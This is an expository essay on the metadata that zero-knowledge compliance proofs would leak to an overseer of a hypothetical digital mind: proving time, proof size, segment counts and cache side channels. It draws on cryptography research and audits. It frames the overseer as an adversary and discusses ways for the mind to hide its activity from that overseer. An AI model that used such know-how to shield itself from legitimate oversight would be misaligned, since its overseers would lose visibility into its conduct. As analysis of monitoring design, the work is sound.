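# Information that zero-knowledge compliance proofs still leak

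## What a compliance proof hides and what it leaves in view

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. Working systems already use these proofs to hide digital payment amounts and to show that a program ran correctly on private data.

A zero-knowledge compliance proof would let an overseer verify, without reading a digital mind's computation, that the mind obeys a rule. A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation, so reading that computation would expose everything the mind thought. No digital mind is overseen this way, and the evidence about how such proofs would work comes from proof systems that people built for other purposes.

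In outline, the mind's hardware would record an execution trace, the step-by-step record of the computation, while the mind is active. An episode is one stretch of activity covered by one proof. The mind publishes a commitment to the trace, which works like a sealed envelope in that outsiders cannot read the contents and the mind cannot later swap them. The rule is a predicate, a test that a trace passes or fails, such as "at no step did the program send data to an address outside the permitted list". The prover, here a program and the hardware it runs on, takes the trace as its secret input, or witness, and computes a proof that the committed trace passes the test. The overseer checks the proof and files it. The statement is everything the two sides share in advance, including the predicate, the public inputs and any limit on the size of the computation.

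The overseer keeps the proofs on file, and the cryptography doesn't require anyone to delete them. The overseer can also record when each proof arrived, how big it was and which rule it concerned.

### Zero knowledge by simulation

"Reveals nothing else" is hard to define because the verifier may already know a good deal, so cryptographers use a thought experiment. In *How To Simulate It*, Lindell (2017) informally describes a proof as zero-knowledge if a simulator, an algorithm that never receives the witness, can generate the verifier's view from the statement alone. If nobody can tell the simulator's output from the record of a real proof, then the verifier could have produced that record itself and learned nothing new from the proof.

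The formal version adds quantifiers. For every efficient verifier V\*, including one that cheats, there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every true statement x with witness w and every piece of prior knowledge z,

output of V\*(x, z) after a proof by P(x, w) ≈ output of S(x), with V\*(x, z) at its disposal.

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage. The definition requires only that this hold when the witness w appears on the left and not on the right.

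Lindell's worked example is graph colouring. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a valid three-colouring gives every point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover has a valid colouring and wants to keep it secret. In each round, it shuffles the three colours at random, seals each point's colour in a separate commitment and sends the commitments to the verifier. The verifier picks a line at random, the prover opens the commitments for the two points it joins, and the verifier checks that their colours differ. If the prover has no valid colouring, at least one line must fail this check, so in a graph with E lines the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/E in each round. After n·E rounds, where n is the number of points, the chance that a cheating prover has escaped detection is below e^(−n).

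The simulator has no colouring. It picks a line at random, seals two different random colours in the envelopes at the line's ends, puts zeros in every other envelope, and hands them all to the verifier's program. If the program picks the same line, the simulator opens those two envelopes and the round is done. If the program picks another line, the simulator resets it to the start of the round and tries again. This takes E attempts on average. The simulator discards the failed attempts, and what remains looks like a real proof, with two open envelopes containing different random colours and the rest sealed.

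The prior knowledge z matters when an overseer keeps earlier proofs. A lecturer at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) raises the worry that a verifier might learn more from many rounds than from one, and offers the version of the definition that includes z as the solution. Earlier proofs can be included in z, so the guarantee still holds for the transcripts when proofs are repeated. It does not cover a long record of arrival times.

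### Outside the definition

The zero-knowledge guarantee covers what is in the transcript of the proof. In *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025), the transcript is the complete log of the interaction between prover and verifier. Lindell defines a party's view as its input, its random bits and the messages it received. Neither definition mentions the timing of messages.

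The colouring simulator may make dozens of failed attempts for every round it completes, but the proof of zero knowledge still works because the view does not include elapsed time. If the view included timestamps, the simulator would also have to reproduce, from the statement alone, how long the honest prover took, which can depend on the witness. In the cryptocurrency Zcash, for example, Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020) observed in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* that the time to generate a proof varied with the hidden payment amount.

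The definition of zero knowledge also doesn't cover when or how often someone produces proofs. It compares a real proof with a simulated one, given that a proof takes place, so the comparison is the same whether someone produces forty proofs in a minute or none for a week.

The statement being proved can also reveal information about the witness. The simulator receives the statement as input, so the definition of zero knowledge doesn't count this as a leak. Suppose a regime has a special predicate for episodes in which the mind touches a bank account. A proof under that predicate reveals to the overseer that the mind touched a bank account, even if the proof fully meets the definition.

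*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) lets an analyst prove that a piece of software has a security hole without revealing the hole. It compiles the software into a circuit, a fixed network of arithmetic operations that accepts only a valid execution in which the bug occurs. The proof adds no information about the secret input, but both parties need the circuit, which must be big enough for the execution. The circuit therefore reveals an upper bound on the execution's length, as it also does in TinyRAM, the earlier system on which Cheesecloth builds. In Pantry and Buffet, the circuit reveals an upper limit for every loop. With vRAM, the verifier learns every instruction that the program ran, though not the values in memory. Gaps in a compiler can also leak information. Cheesecloth does not support exceptions (a programming language's way of handling errors), so using it on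 software that contains them reveals that the secret run throws none.

Cuéllar and colleagues argued that this leakage needs a formal treatment but left the framework to future work. Their one-paragraph remark may be the most important part of the paper for a compliance regime, because a mind under oversight makes proofs all day, each with its own bound T, while an analyst reporting a bug makes only one and can accept a loose bound.

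Leakage functions, which cryptographers use in work on encrypted databases, also suit compliance proofs. A leakage function explicitly lists what a protocol may reveal beyond what its definition already grants. The simulator must reproduce everything the observer sees from that function's output and the public parameters. Encryption has always had a small leakage function built in. In the definition of secure encryption that Lindell presents, the hypothetical adversary who never sees the ciphertext still receives the length of the message, since ordinary encryption does not hide length.

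For a compliance proof the function might read

L(episode) = (arrival time, proof size, bound on trace length, predicate, pass or fail).

A regime is secure with respect to a leakage list L if a simulator given only L and the public inputs can reproduce the overseer's whole file, including timestamps. Two episodes with the same entries in L then look alike to the overseer. If an entry differs, the overseer may be able to infer something from it, but the designer has at least had to write that entry down.

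Declaring leakage does not reduce it, and designers tend to permit a lot of it. In *Aspire*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "ideal" zero leakage, under which an encrypted database reveals only its public parameters, from "restricted" zero leakage, which also reveals the database's size and the timing, number and type of operations. They build for the restricted kind. They point out that hiding the timing would require running dummy operations constantly, and that no known attack of the sort they defend against uses such metadata, which depends largely on outside circumstances and carries no stable trace of the stored data.

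That trade is sensible for a database but carries over badly to a mind. The secret in a database is the records, and when someone queries them is mostly incidental. A mind might also want to keep private when it was active and for how long. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who knows a client's habits, such as looking up certain restaurants at mealtimes, may still infer the query with high accuracy. They reasonably treat that knowledge as external to the cryptography, but an overseer who has watched the same mind for years would have a great deal of it.

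### Short proofs that are not private

Many proofs labeled zero-knowledge are not. Systems that prove the execution of ordinary programs, known as zkVMs, are mostly built for succinctness, meaning that the proof is short and quick to check even when the computation was enormous. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) warns that people commonly use "zk" for systems without the zero-knowledge property, and that adding privacy would make the systems more complex and give the prover more work. According to a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM*, most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the user wraps each proof inside a second, private one, which takes much more computation. The firm develops its own zkVM, Jolt, and reports that Jolt now hides the witness directly, adding about 3 kilobytes to each proof and almost no proving time. If the developer's figures hold up, zero knowledge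 now adds little overhead in at least one design.

RISC Zero, another zkVM, had privacy among its aims from the start. In July 2024 its maintainers published a notice, *RISC Zero zkVM notes on zero-knowledge* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2024), after Ulrich Haböck and Al Kindi found that several proof systems of the same family, called STARKs, did not provably meet the requirements for zero knowledge. The notice covers versions up to 1.0.2 and lists the severity as low. The maintainers knew of no attack. In its undated *Cryptographic Security Model*, the company states that it targets perfect zero knowledge but has not written a mathematical argument to show it, and that users with critical privacy requirements should take caution. A missing proof of secrecy is a much weaker finding than a demonstrated leak, but a mind whose thoughts are the witness would clearly have critical privacy requirements,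 so that caution would apply to it.

*Chosen-Instance Attack*, a December 2024 post by Nicolas Mohnblatt for Bain Capital Crypto, disputes the belief that a succinct proof without zero knowledge is too short to reveal much about the secret witness. Most such systems encode the witness as a polynomial, and each proof reveals the polynomial's value at one or more points. Because d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d, an adversary who collects enough proofs about the same witness can interpolate the polynomial and recover the entire witness.

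In a non-interactive proof, the prover derives the points by hashing the statement and its own messages. The same statement and witness therefore always give the same proof, and an adversary learns nothing new by asking again. To get new points, the adversary has to vary the statement while the witness stays the same. Applications make this possible by attaching a fresh public number, called a nonce, to each request to stop anyone from replaying an old proof. Each new nonce creates a new statement about the same witness, with new points. If the statement is also mixed into the polynomial, the adversary, who knows the statement, can compute its contribution and subtract it.

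Mohnblatt estimates that each hash-based proof, such as a STARK, reveals 20 to 50 points. A trace of 2^20 steps gives a polynomial with about a million coefficients, so 21,000 to 52,000 proofs would be enough to recover a column of the trace if no point repeated. At one request a second, that would take six to fifteen hours. The overseer would need the right to request proofs about the same sealed episode repeatedly, which a regime could refuse. But Mohnblatt also notes that even one proof can act as a fingerprint of its witness, so an overseer with a guess about what the mind had computed might be able to test it without repeated requests.

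True zero knowledge stops both attacks, and a compliance regime needs it. From here on, "compliance proof" means a proof that hides its witness.

### Where the overseer stands

How much leaks also depends on what the overseer can observe. In the simplest case, it receives proofs over a network connection and sees each proof, the statement being proved, the time it arrives, and whether an expected proof is missing. It follows the protocol, keeps everything it observes, and may have written the predicates.

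An overseer who can run a program on the prover's processor can learn more. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024) studied this kind of attack in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. Reading from the cache takes between a few clock cycles and a few dozen, while reading from main memory can take as many as 300. The attacker empties part of the cache, waits, and then times its own access to the same data. If the access is fast, the prover has just used that data. If the prover's hash function accesses different memory locations for different inputs, the attacker learns about those inputs, some of which may come straight from the witness. Mukherjee and colleagues found potential leaks of this kind in several widely used arithmetic libraries. They also rewrote some of them to run in constant time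 and found that this need not slow the code much, so the leak looks fixable if a prover's developers make the effort.

In *Fault Injection Attacks Against zkSTARKs*, Dalton, Schofnegger and Page (2026) present what they believe is the first study of deliberately induced hardware errors in zkSTARK provers. An overseer who induces such errors is tampering with the prover rather than just observing it, which is a greater threat to the mind than leaked metadata.

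RISC Zero states plainly that whoever generates the proofs can see the secret data, and that includes an overseer who runs the prover. Whoever runs the mind can also see the data, since the trace is in that machine's memory before any proof exists. Compliance proofs therefore protect a mind's privacy only if the mind, or someone it trusts, controls both the hardware it thinks on and the hardware that generates the proofs. A mind that rents its computing from its overseer gets no privacy from them. The case worth studying is a remote overseer, with a harder variant in which the overseer can also measure the prover's hardware.

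### Counting the leak

A strict standard, which programmers call noninterference, allows no leakage. Under Cuéllar and colleagues' definition, two runs that differ only in their private inputs must produce the same public outputs. A compliance regime with visible arrival times and sizes fails this standard, as does nearly everything else, so comparing regimes that fail requires measuring how much each one leaks.

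Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a secret X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), so that four equally likely values make 2 bits. Let Y be what the overseer observes. The mutual information between them is the average drop in uncertainty,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known.

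Min-entropy leakage instead measures how much the observation improves the overseer's best single guess. If the overseer guesses right with probability V before the observation and V′ on average after it, the leakage is log₂(V′/V), so one bit means the chance of a correct guess has doubled.

Suppose an episode is equally likely to be conversation, planning, recollection or idling. Planning always yields a long proof and the other three a short one, and the overseer sees only whether the proof is long or short. Its uncertainty about the kind of episode starts at 2 bits. A long proof, which it sees a quarter of the time, reduces this to zero. A short proof leaves three equally likely kinds, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. The overseer's chance of guessing the kind correctly starts at 1/4. After seeing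 the length, it is right every time the proof is long and one time in three when it is short, so its overall chance is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The chance has doubled, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit.

Both numbers are averages, and averages can be misleading about rare events. Suppose that one episode in a thousand is a crisis, and that a crisis always produces a proof of a size that no other episode produces. The mutual information is about 0.011 bits per episode. The min-entropy leakage is only 0.0014 bits, because an overseer who always guessed "no crisis" would already be right 99.9 per cent of the time. By both measures the regime leaks almost nothing, yet the overseer detects every crisis with certainty. For a mind that cares most about privacy during crises, leakage should therefore be checked separately for each possible observation.

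In an invented regime that illustrates these measures, a digital mind completes 10,000 episodes a day and submits at most one proof a second. Each episode's length is independent of the others and equally likely to be any power of two from 2^20 steps (about a million) to 2^30 (about a billion). This gives eleven tiers, each with about 909 episodes a day. The average length is about 195 million steps, and the top tier accounts for half of all the computation. The lengths of real episodes would not be powers of two, though Mukherjee and colleagues mention that provers may extend a trace to such a length for convenience.

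If the overseer learns only the tier of each episode, its chance of naming the tier rises from 1/11 to certainty. Both measures then give log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits per episode, or about 34,600 bits a day. An episode's length may also correlate with other things, such as the subject of the thought or the mood behind it, but one tier cannot reveal more than 3.46 bits about any of them.

Arrival times could carry more than that. A day has 86,400 seconds, and in this regime 10,000 of them contain a submission. If every arrangement of those 10,000 seconds were equally likely, the arrival times would hold about 44,700 bits, or 4.5 per episode. Much of that might mean nothing, since the total includes network jitter as well as information about the mind.

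## How long a proof takes to compute

A proof's arrival time depends on when the episode ended, how long the proof took to compute and how long the network took to deliver it. Proving time can depend on the trace's values as well as its length.

### Why the values matter

Groth16, a widely used proof system with very short proofs, shows how this happens. Its prover holds a list of witness values a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A one-time setup supplies a matching list of points P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve on which adding two points gives a third. Much of the prover's work consists of computing

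a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + aₙPₙ,

which cryptographers call a multi-scalar multiplication.

The notation aP means a copies of P added together. Since a can have around 250 binary digits, adding the copies one by one would take far too long. A simple program instead reads the digits of a from left to right, doubling a running total at every digit and adding P whenever the digit is 1. A typical value then takes about 250 doublings and 125 additions. If a is 1, the term is P and takes one addition. A program built for speed skips any term where a is 0, since it adds nothing to the sum. Production provers mostly use a faster method that shares work between terms, but they can skip zeros too.

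These sums take up most of the running time, 88 to 92 per cent in a profile of the open-source prover libsnark in *if-ZKP* (2024). Most of the rest goes to the number-theoretic transform, which converts a polynomial between its coefficients and its values at many points. Many of the witness values are zero. According to *SZKP* (2024), which describes a hardware accelerator for Groth16, the zeros and ones among these values relate to the outcomes of branches and conditionals in the program. In a compliance proof, they would record which way the mind's computation went at each branch.

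Total running time reveals roughly how many values are non-zero, but not which ones. Suppose the prover splits a 64-bit payment into its binary digits. Larger payments have more non-zero digits on average, but a payment of 2^40 units has only one, the same as a payment of 1, while a payment of 2^40 − 1 has forty. If every 64-bit amount were equally likely, an observer who learned the exact count would gain about 4 of the 64 bits. For a trace with a million binary values, the count carries at most 20 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a mind's thoughts, but it might be enough to distinguish two kinds of episode that usually have different counts.

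### Measurements on Zcash and Penumbra

Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson looked for this effect in Zcash's own prover by timing proofs for transactions of different amounts. They describe the correlation between proving time and amount as strong. Tramèr explained in a 2020 conference talk, *Linking anonymous transactions via remote side-channel attacks*, that the multipliers in the sum are in effect the binary digits of the transaction's secrets, and that the prover skips the zeros. The researchers did not find the same leak in Monero, another private cryptocurrency, which uses constant-time code, meaning its running time does not depend on secret values.

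The experiment shows that proving time leaks information to someone who can measure it. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a remote attacker could exploit this in Zcash as it then worked. A remote observer sees when a transaction appears on the network but usually doesn't know when the sender's computer started the proof, and so cannot tell how long the proof took. Tramèr said remote timing might be possible if a user makes payments at regular intervals or sends the proving work to an outside service. Tramèr and colleagues also considered an attacker who can trigger the transaction.

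Ordinary features of a compliance regime could reveal how long a proof takes to compute. An overseer that requires a proof every hour knows when each one should start. An overseer that sends the mind a request and receives a proof about the reply knows roughly when the work began, because the request triggered it. If the mind rents a prover, anyone watching the connection can time the gap between the upload of the trace and the return of the proof. If a prover starts on each episode as soon as it finishes the one before, the gap between the arrivals of two consecutive proofs is roughly the second proof's running time.

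It is less clear whether Zcash ever removed the leak. Tramèr said in his talk that everything he described had been fixed, but the summary he and his co-authors published lists fixes for their attacks on the network software and none for the prover's timing. He recommended that developers aim for constant-time operations in the prover, as they already do for digital signatures.

The security firm Zellic took a similar measurement while auditing Penumbra, a blockchain for private trading, and reported it as *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, a finding in its *Penumbra Smart Contract Security Assessment* (2024). Zellic ran Penumbra's benchmark for proofs of spending 100 times with an amount of 1 and 100 times with an amount of 0. The proofs took an average of 341.16 milliseconds for the non-zero amount and 334.80 for zero, a difference of 1.9 per cent. (Zellic describes the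 non-zero proofs as faster, but its printed results show they were slower.) All the runs used the same circuit, with 34,630 constraints, so the size of the computation cannot explain the gap.

The two amounts differ in only one binary digit, and a single curve addition takes far less than six milliseconds, so other witness values must have changed too. Zellic suggests that times for spending proofs may vary unusually widely because Penumbra's circuit handles dummy payments specially. The result is good evidence that this prover's time depends on secret values, but it doesn't reliably show how much time each secret digit adds.

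A single timing would also be weak evidence of which amount was used. Zellic reports ranges of 340.02 to 342.66 and 334.04 to 335.67 milliseconds around the two averages. If these are the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals, single runs varied by roughly four to seven milliseconds, about as much as the difference between the averages. An observer who timed one proof perfectly would then guess correctly between the two amounts about seven times in ten, though averaging over many proofs would improve their accuracy.

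Penumbra Labs acknowledged the finding but replied that it was outside its threat model. Zellic had also rated the likelihood as low. That seems fair for a person who makes occasional payments. But Zellic also named cases where the leak might matter, all involving software that predictably starts proving in response to network traffic, such as a trading program updating its prices. A digital mind that proves its compliance after every message would behave similarly.

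NCC Group (2023), another security firm, reached a similar judgment in an audit for the Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain. It found that the timing of some operations could leak information about secret keys and amounts, and that developers could fix most of these leaks with negligible overhead. The exception was a leak in the decryption of amounts, which had no low-overhead fix. NCC Group considered leaks of amounts harder to exploit because individual transactions do not repeat. A mind's episodes might not repeat exactly either, but an overseer would see thousands from the same mind on the same hardware, and many would probably be similar.

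### An observer on the same processor

An observer on the prover's own machine can tell when the work began and can learn far more than the total time it took. Mukherjee and colleagues consider three such observers. The first plants malware on the prover's personal computer or attacks it through its web browser. The second rents space on the same cloud machine as the prover. The third is the cloud operator itself, to which the prover sends only encrypted data. The machine decrypts the data inside a secure enclave, a part of the processor meant to be closed even to the machine's owner, so the operator has to find a weakness in the enclave or spy on the cache.

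They used two well-known techniques, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the prover to share a copy of the same software library in memory, and it lets the attacker tell which 64-byte block of the library the prover has just used. Prime+Probe needs no shared library, but on their test machine it could narrow the location only to 1,024 bytes. Both work from a different core of the same processor because the cores share their largest cache.

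One leak comes from ordinary addition. Provers do arithmetic modulo a large prime p, so numbers wrap around when they reach p. Many libraries add two numbers and then subtract p only if the sum reaches p. An attacker who can see whether the processor fetched the subtraction code learns whether that happened. Mukherjee and colleagues identified leaky libraries including ff, ff-ce and ark-ff for Rust, galois for Python and circomlibjs for TypeScript. Ark-ff is part of Arkworks, whose Groth16 prover Zellic timed.

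The hash function Poseidon, designed to need little computation inside proofs, has this leak when it runs on such a library. It begins by adding a fixed public constant to each secret input. If the constant is near the middle of the range, an attacker who sees whether the program subtracts can rule out half the possible inputs, which reveals one bit. Constants near either end of the range can reveal more. In a version that works modulo 2^31 − 1, or about 2.1 billion, the smallest constant is about 3.1 million. The program then subtracts only for inputs within 3.1 million of the top of the range, or one in 690, so an attacker who sees a subtraction learns about nine bits.

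Reinforced Concrete, a hash function built around lookup tables, leaks information through which table entries it reads. In one version, the table has 659 entries spread over 21 blocks of cache. A Flush+Reload attacker who identifies the block typically narrows the possible entries from 659 to 32, gaining 4.36 bits per lookup. A Prime+Probe attacker usually narrows them only to 512, gaining 0.36 bits.

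Mukherjee and colleagues worked out what share of the whole hash input each attack would recover:

| Hash function | Flush+Reload, average | Prime+Probe, average | Flush+Reload, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon, 31-bit field | 3.2% | 3.2% | 29% |
| Poseidon, 64-bit field | 1.6% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Reinforced Concrete, BLS12-381 curve | 46% | 3.8% | 54% |
| Reinforced Concrete, BN-254 curve | 46% | 3.4% | 100% |

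The best cases require the luckiest outcome for every element of the input at once. This would almost never happen with random inputs, so the averages are a better guide.

A small leak can be enough to sort secrets into groups. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a prover who hashes five-digit telephone numbers from the Falkland Islands and eight-digit ones from Norway. The attacker cannot read any number but can tell which country it comes from. An observer might sort a mind's episodes the same way if the numbers hashed for one kind tended to be small and those for another kind large.

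How much an attacker gains also depends on where the proof system uses the hash. In the membership proofs that Mukherjee and colleagues examined for elliptic-curve systems, the secret goes directly into the hash function, so every leaked bit is a bit of the secret. STARK provers, which many zkVMs use, first turn each column of the trace into a polynomial, evaluate it at many new points, and hash those evaluations. An attacker who recovered enough of the evaluations in full could reconstruct the entire column, as in Mohnblatt's attack. The random masking that provides zero knowledge would not prevent this, because the attacker would recover the masks from the same hash inputs. But if each evaluation leaks only a few bits, the trace has some accidental protection, because changing one trace value changes nearly all the evaluations and the attacker must search an enormous number of combinations.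 Mukherjee and colleagues left open whether an attacker could instead spy on the step before hashing, which works on the raw trace.

The researchers did not attack a complete proof system. In some demonstrations they inserted extra instructions to place the two branches in different cache blocks, which a compiler may or may not do by itself. After talking with specialists, they concluded that turning an isolated leak into a full attack is mostly engineering. They also report a veteran's view that buying a ready-made software exploit is often cheaper. An overseer with that sort of access could copy the trace from memory, so cache timing matters most where something prevents direct reading, such as an enclave or the isolation between a cloud provider's customers.

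Developers have been slow to take responsibility for timing leaks. Several of the leaky libraries carry warnings about timing, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found these libraries in the code of Mina, Sui, Light Protocol and other projects. They knew of no security audit of a zero-knowledge library that had included timing attacks in its threat model, but NCC Group and Zellic had by then reported timing leaks in their audits of zero-knowledge software. However, in the proof systems Plonky2 and Plonky3, the leaky branch occurs too rarely for a practical attack, and Mukherjee and colleagues found no leaky version of Poseidon in Aztec.

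### Removing the dependence on values

Constant-time code follows the same path whatever the secret is. To add modulo p, it always subtracts p from the sum and then picks the right result without branching. Mukherjee and colleagues measured slowdowns of 7 to 16 per cent for Poseidon, the largest being from 1.997 to 2.318 microseconds per hash. The more time a prover spends on other work, the less it would slow down overall.

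That figure does not apply to the sums in Groth16, where skipping zeros can save most of the work. Suppose nine-tenths of the witness values are zeros and ones. A prover that processed every value as a full-size number would do roughly ten times as much work on the sums as one that took shortcuts for zeros and ones. A more careful design could avoid much of this extra work. The public circuit usually shows which values must be 0 or 1, so the prover could perform one addition for each of these, discarding the result when the value is 0, and process only the remaining values as full-size numbers.

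Constant-time source code can also stop being constant-time when a compiler translates it for the processor. Mondoo's *The curve25519-dalek crate before 4* records a case in which the compiler removed a constant-time operation on secret numbers, affecting versions of this Rust cryptography library before 4.1.3. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest writing the sensitive parts in assembly language, which bypasses the compiler's optimisations. Somebody would have to test the compiled version of a mind's prover, and retest it after each change of compiler, because a one-off audit of the source would not catch what the compiler alters.

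Work on faster provers may shrink or enlarge the leak. *ZKProphet* (2025), a study of proving on graphics processors, found that the best libraries have sped up multi-scalar multiplication so much that the number-theoretic transform is now the bottleneck. The transform performs the same sequence of additions and multiplications for any input of a given size. If that arithmetic is constant-time, a prover that spends most of its time on the transform should reveal less about its values. The algorithm in *SRE* (2026) probably has the opposite effect. It looks for matching bits among the multipliers in a sum to avoid repeating work, and stops searching once the savings no longer justify the effort. The time saved should therefore depend on how similar the multipliers are, and in Groth16 many of them are witness values. Both papers are about speed, so these effects on privacy are inferences that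 need to be measured.

### The length of the trace remains

Even perfect constant-time arithmetic leaves a large leak. Proving time can be written roughly as

T ≈ f(n) + g(w) + noise,

where n is the length of the trace and g(w) is the part that depends on the values in the witness w. Constant-time arithmetic makes g(w) the same for every witness of a given length. It does nothing about f(n), which grows at least in proportion to n because the prover has to process every step.

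In a zkVM, a secret value can also change the trace length n by determining whether the program takes a short branch or a long one. zkSecurity's *Non-unified Curve Addition May Leak Information about Addends*, an undated audit finding, describes this problem in a routine for adding points on an elliptic curve. The routine uses one formula when the two points differ and another when they are equal, and it returns immediately in certain special cases. If these paths take different numbers of zkVM cycles, the trace length may reveal which one the program took. The auditors noted that the routine appeared to handle only public values in practice, in which case the leak would do no harm.

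Three remedies have been proposed. The first is for the program to compute both formulas and keep the right answer, which takes as many cycles as the two combined. The second is to add idle cycles to the shorter paths until all paths have the same length. This works only if the verifier cannot distinguish idle cycles from real ones, and developers have to update the number of idle cycles whenever the zkVM changes. zkSecurity warns that a mistake in this padding could cause a severe lapse in privacy. The third is to use a different curve, where a single formula covers every case, but this would require an entirely new implementation.

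Such remedies suit a small routine with three outcomes. A digital mind presumably has a vast number of branches, and how long it thinks may depend on what it is thinking about. Executing every branch to hide the one actually taken would be infeasible, so the length would still vary somewhat unless the regime padded whole episodes.

In the invented regime with 10,000 episodes a day, the prover must handle about 22.6 million steps a second to keep up. If it devotes its full power to one episode at a time and its running time is proportional to trace length, a trace of 2^20 steps takes 0.05 seconds and a trace of 2^30 steps takes 48 seconds. The two shortest tiers differ by about 46 milliseconds. In their network attacks, Tramèr and colleagues could distinguish delays of about 1.5 milliseconds between London and Zurich, so ordinary network jitter would probably not hide even this smallest gap.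 An overseer who knew the starting times could work out the tier of almost every episode. A difference of 1.9 per cent, like the one Zellic measured, would matter only when comparing episodes in the same tier.

### Holding the proof until a deadline

A remote overseer sees the proof only when the prover sends it, so the prover can hide its running time by waiting. Suppose the prover starts at 12:00, needs at most 50 seconds for any permitted episode, and always sends the proof at 12:01. The overseer then can't tell from the arrival time whether the proof took 5 seconds or 45. It learns only that the work took no more than a minute, which it already knew from the rule. A proof that took longer would arrive late and reveal this, so the deadline has to allow for the slowest case, even though faster proofs then have to wait.

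The deadline for sending a proof must be a set clock time. If the prover instead waited 30 seconds after finishing, a proof that took 40 seconds longer to compute would still arrive 40 seconds later. Tramèr drew this lesson from Monero's wallet, which slept for a fixed time after each batch of work and so revealed how long the work had taken. Random delays are a poor substitute because an observer who can repeat the measurement can average them out. Tramèr recommended acting at fixed times, such as the start of every minute plus an offset particular to each machine. In a compliance regime, this would also hide the exact second at which an episode ended, provided the deadline did not depend on when the episode ended.

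Holding back a finished proof until a fixed deadline doesn't hide the computation time from an observer on the prover's machine. If the proof takes 5 seconds and the deadline is 60, the observer can see the processor go idle for the remaining 55. To hide that, the machine would have to run dummy computation until the deadline, using the processor, cache and memory in the same way as a real proof. The real proof would still need constant-time code, because a cache attack takes its measurements while the prover is computing the proof.

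## How large the proof and the computation behind it are

A deadline hides when the prover finished, but the overseer can still measure the proof's size. In many proof systems, a longer trace gives a larger proof, so the size can reveal roughly how long an episode was.

### Sizes that follow the trace

STARKs, which are hash-based proofs, grow slowly as the trace gets longer. The prover hashes the rows of the encoded trace in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains, which serves as the commitment. The verifier requests a few dozen random rows, and for each one the prover supplies a neighbouring hash at every level so that the verifier can recompute the final value. Doubling the trace adds only one level, so a million rows need about 20 levels and a billion about 30.

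Starknet's *Benchmarks Report* (2025) gives proof sizes for six provers, including S-two, a STARK prover from the company behind the Starknet blockchain. In a benchmark that computes Fibonacci numbers, S-two's trace grew 128-fold, from about 262,000 steps to 33.6 million, while its proof grew only from 790 to 867 kilobytes. Doubling the shortest trace made the proof slightly smaller. An overseer with one S-two proof could probably recognise a very long episode but would struggle to tell neighbouring tiers apart.

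Jolt's proofs were much smaller, at 172 to 259 kilobytes, but their sizes revealed more. In the two hashing benchmarks, runs whose trace lengths fell between the same two powers of two had proofs of the same size. Hashing 1,024 bytes took 112,029 steps and a chain of eight hashes took 69,290, and both proofs were 181.495 kilobytes. Traces long enough to pass the next power of two had larger proofs. The Fibonacci proofs followed the same pattern but were always 3.648 kilobytes smaller than hashing proofs in the same range. The exact byte count therefore revealed both the range of the trace length and which kind of program had run, though a verifier usually knows the program already. If the masking that Jolt now uses to hide the witness adds the same 3 kilobytes to every proof, it will not hide these differences in size.

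The pattern probably comes from rounding. When a program halts in Miden, another zkVM, the prover rounds the length of the longest section of the trace up to the next power of two and pads every section to that length. Proving time then grows roughly with the padded length rather than the true number of steps. S-two seems to round as well, since its reported step counts are all one short of a power of two, and hashing 256 bytes gave the same count as hashing 2,048 bytes. In a regime that uses such a prover, this rounding hides small differences in length without extra work. But Miden keeps operations such as hashing in a separate section, which can become longer than the others. Two episodes with the same number of steps may therefore have different padded lengths because the mind was doing different work.

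### Counting the segments

A very long trace is too large to prove in one piece, so provers split it into segments, prove each one separately and then combine the results. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *zkvm architecture whitepaper details*, a trace can reach a billion instructions, about as long as a trace in the top tier of the invented regime.

If the prover sends the segment proofs without combining them, the overseer can count them. RISC Zero's *proof system* page calls this format a composite receipt, a list of STARKs with one for each segment. Succinct's zkVM, SP1, uses a similar format by default, and Succinct's *Proof Types* states that the total size of these proofs is proportional to the size of the execution.

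Suppose each segment holds 2^20 steps. In the invented regime, the shortest episodes would produce one segment proof and the longest 1,024. The count would identify the tier, revealing the full 3.46 bits. If episodes could have any length up to 2^30 steps, there would be 1,024 possible counts, and the leak could reach 10 bits. A list of segment proofs exposes length far more precisely than the size of a single STARK proof, which grows slowly with length.

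### Wrapping the proof

RISC Zero warns that proofs straight from its main prover leak information about the length of execution. It says that passing them through a second prover removes the leak. The second prover checks the original proof and makes a new one, called a recursive proof, showing that the check succeeded. This works because checking a STARK is itself a short computation, which a prover can run and prove like any other.

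RISC Zero uses two small programs to combine the proofs of an episode's segments into one. According to its documentation, "lift" checks the proof of one segment and produces a new proof that takes the same time to verify whatever the segment's length. "Join" checks two such proofs and replaces them with one. For an episode of 1,024 segments, the prover runs lift 1,024 times and join 1,023 times, and the overseer receives a single proof.

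In Starknet's benchmark, these wrapped proofs stayed the same size. RISC Zero's proof was 223 kilobytes for every input to the hashing program, while the trace grew from 51,280 steps to 81 million and the proving time grew from 11 seconds to 78 minutes. SP1's compressed proofs also stayed the same size, about 1.3 megabytes.

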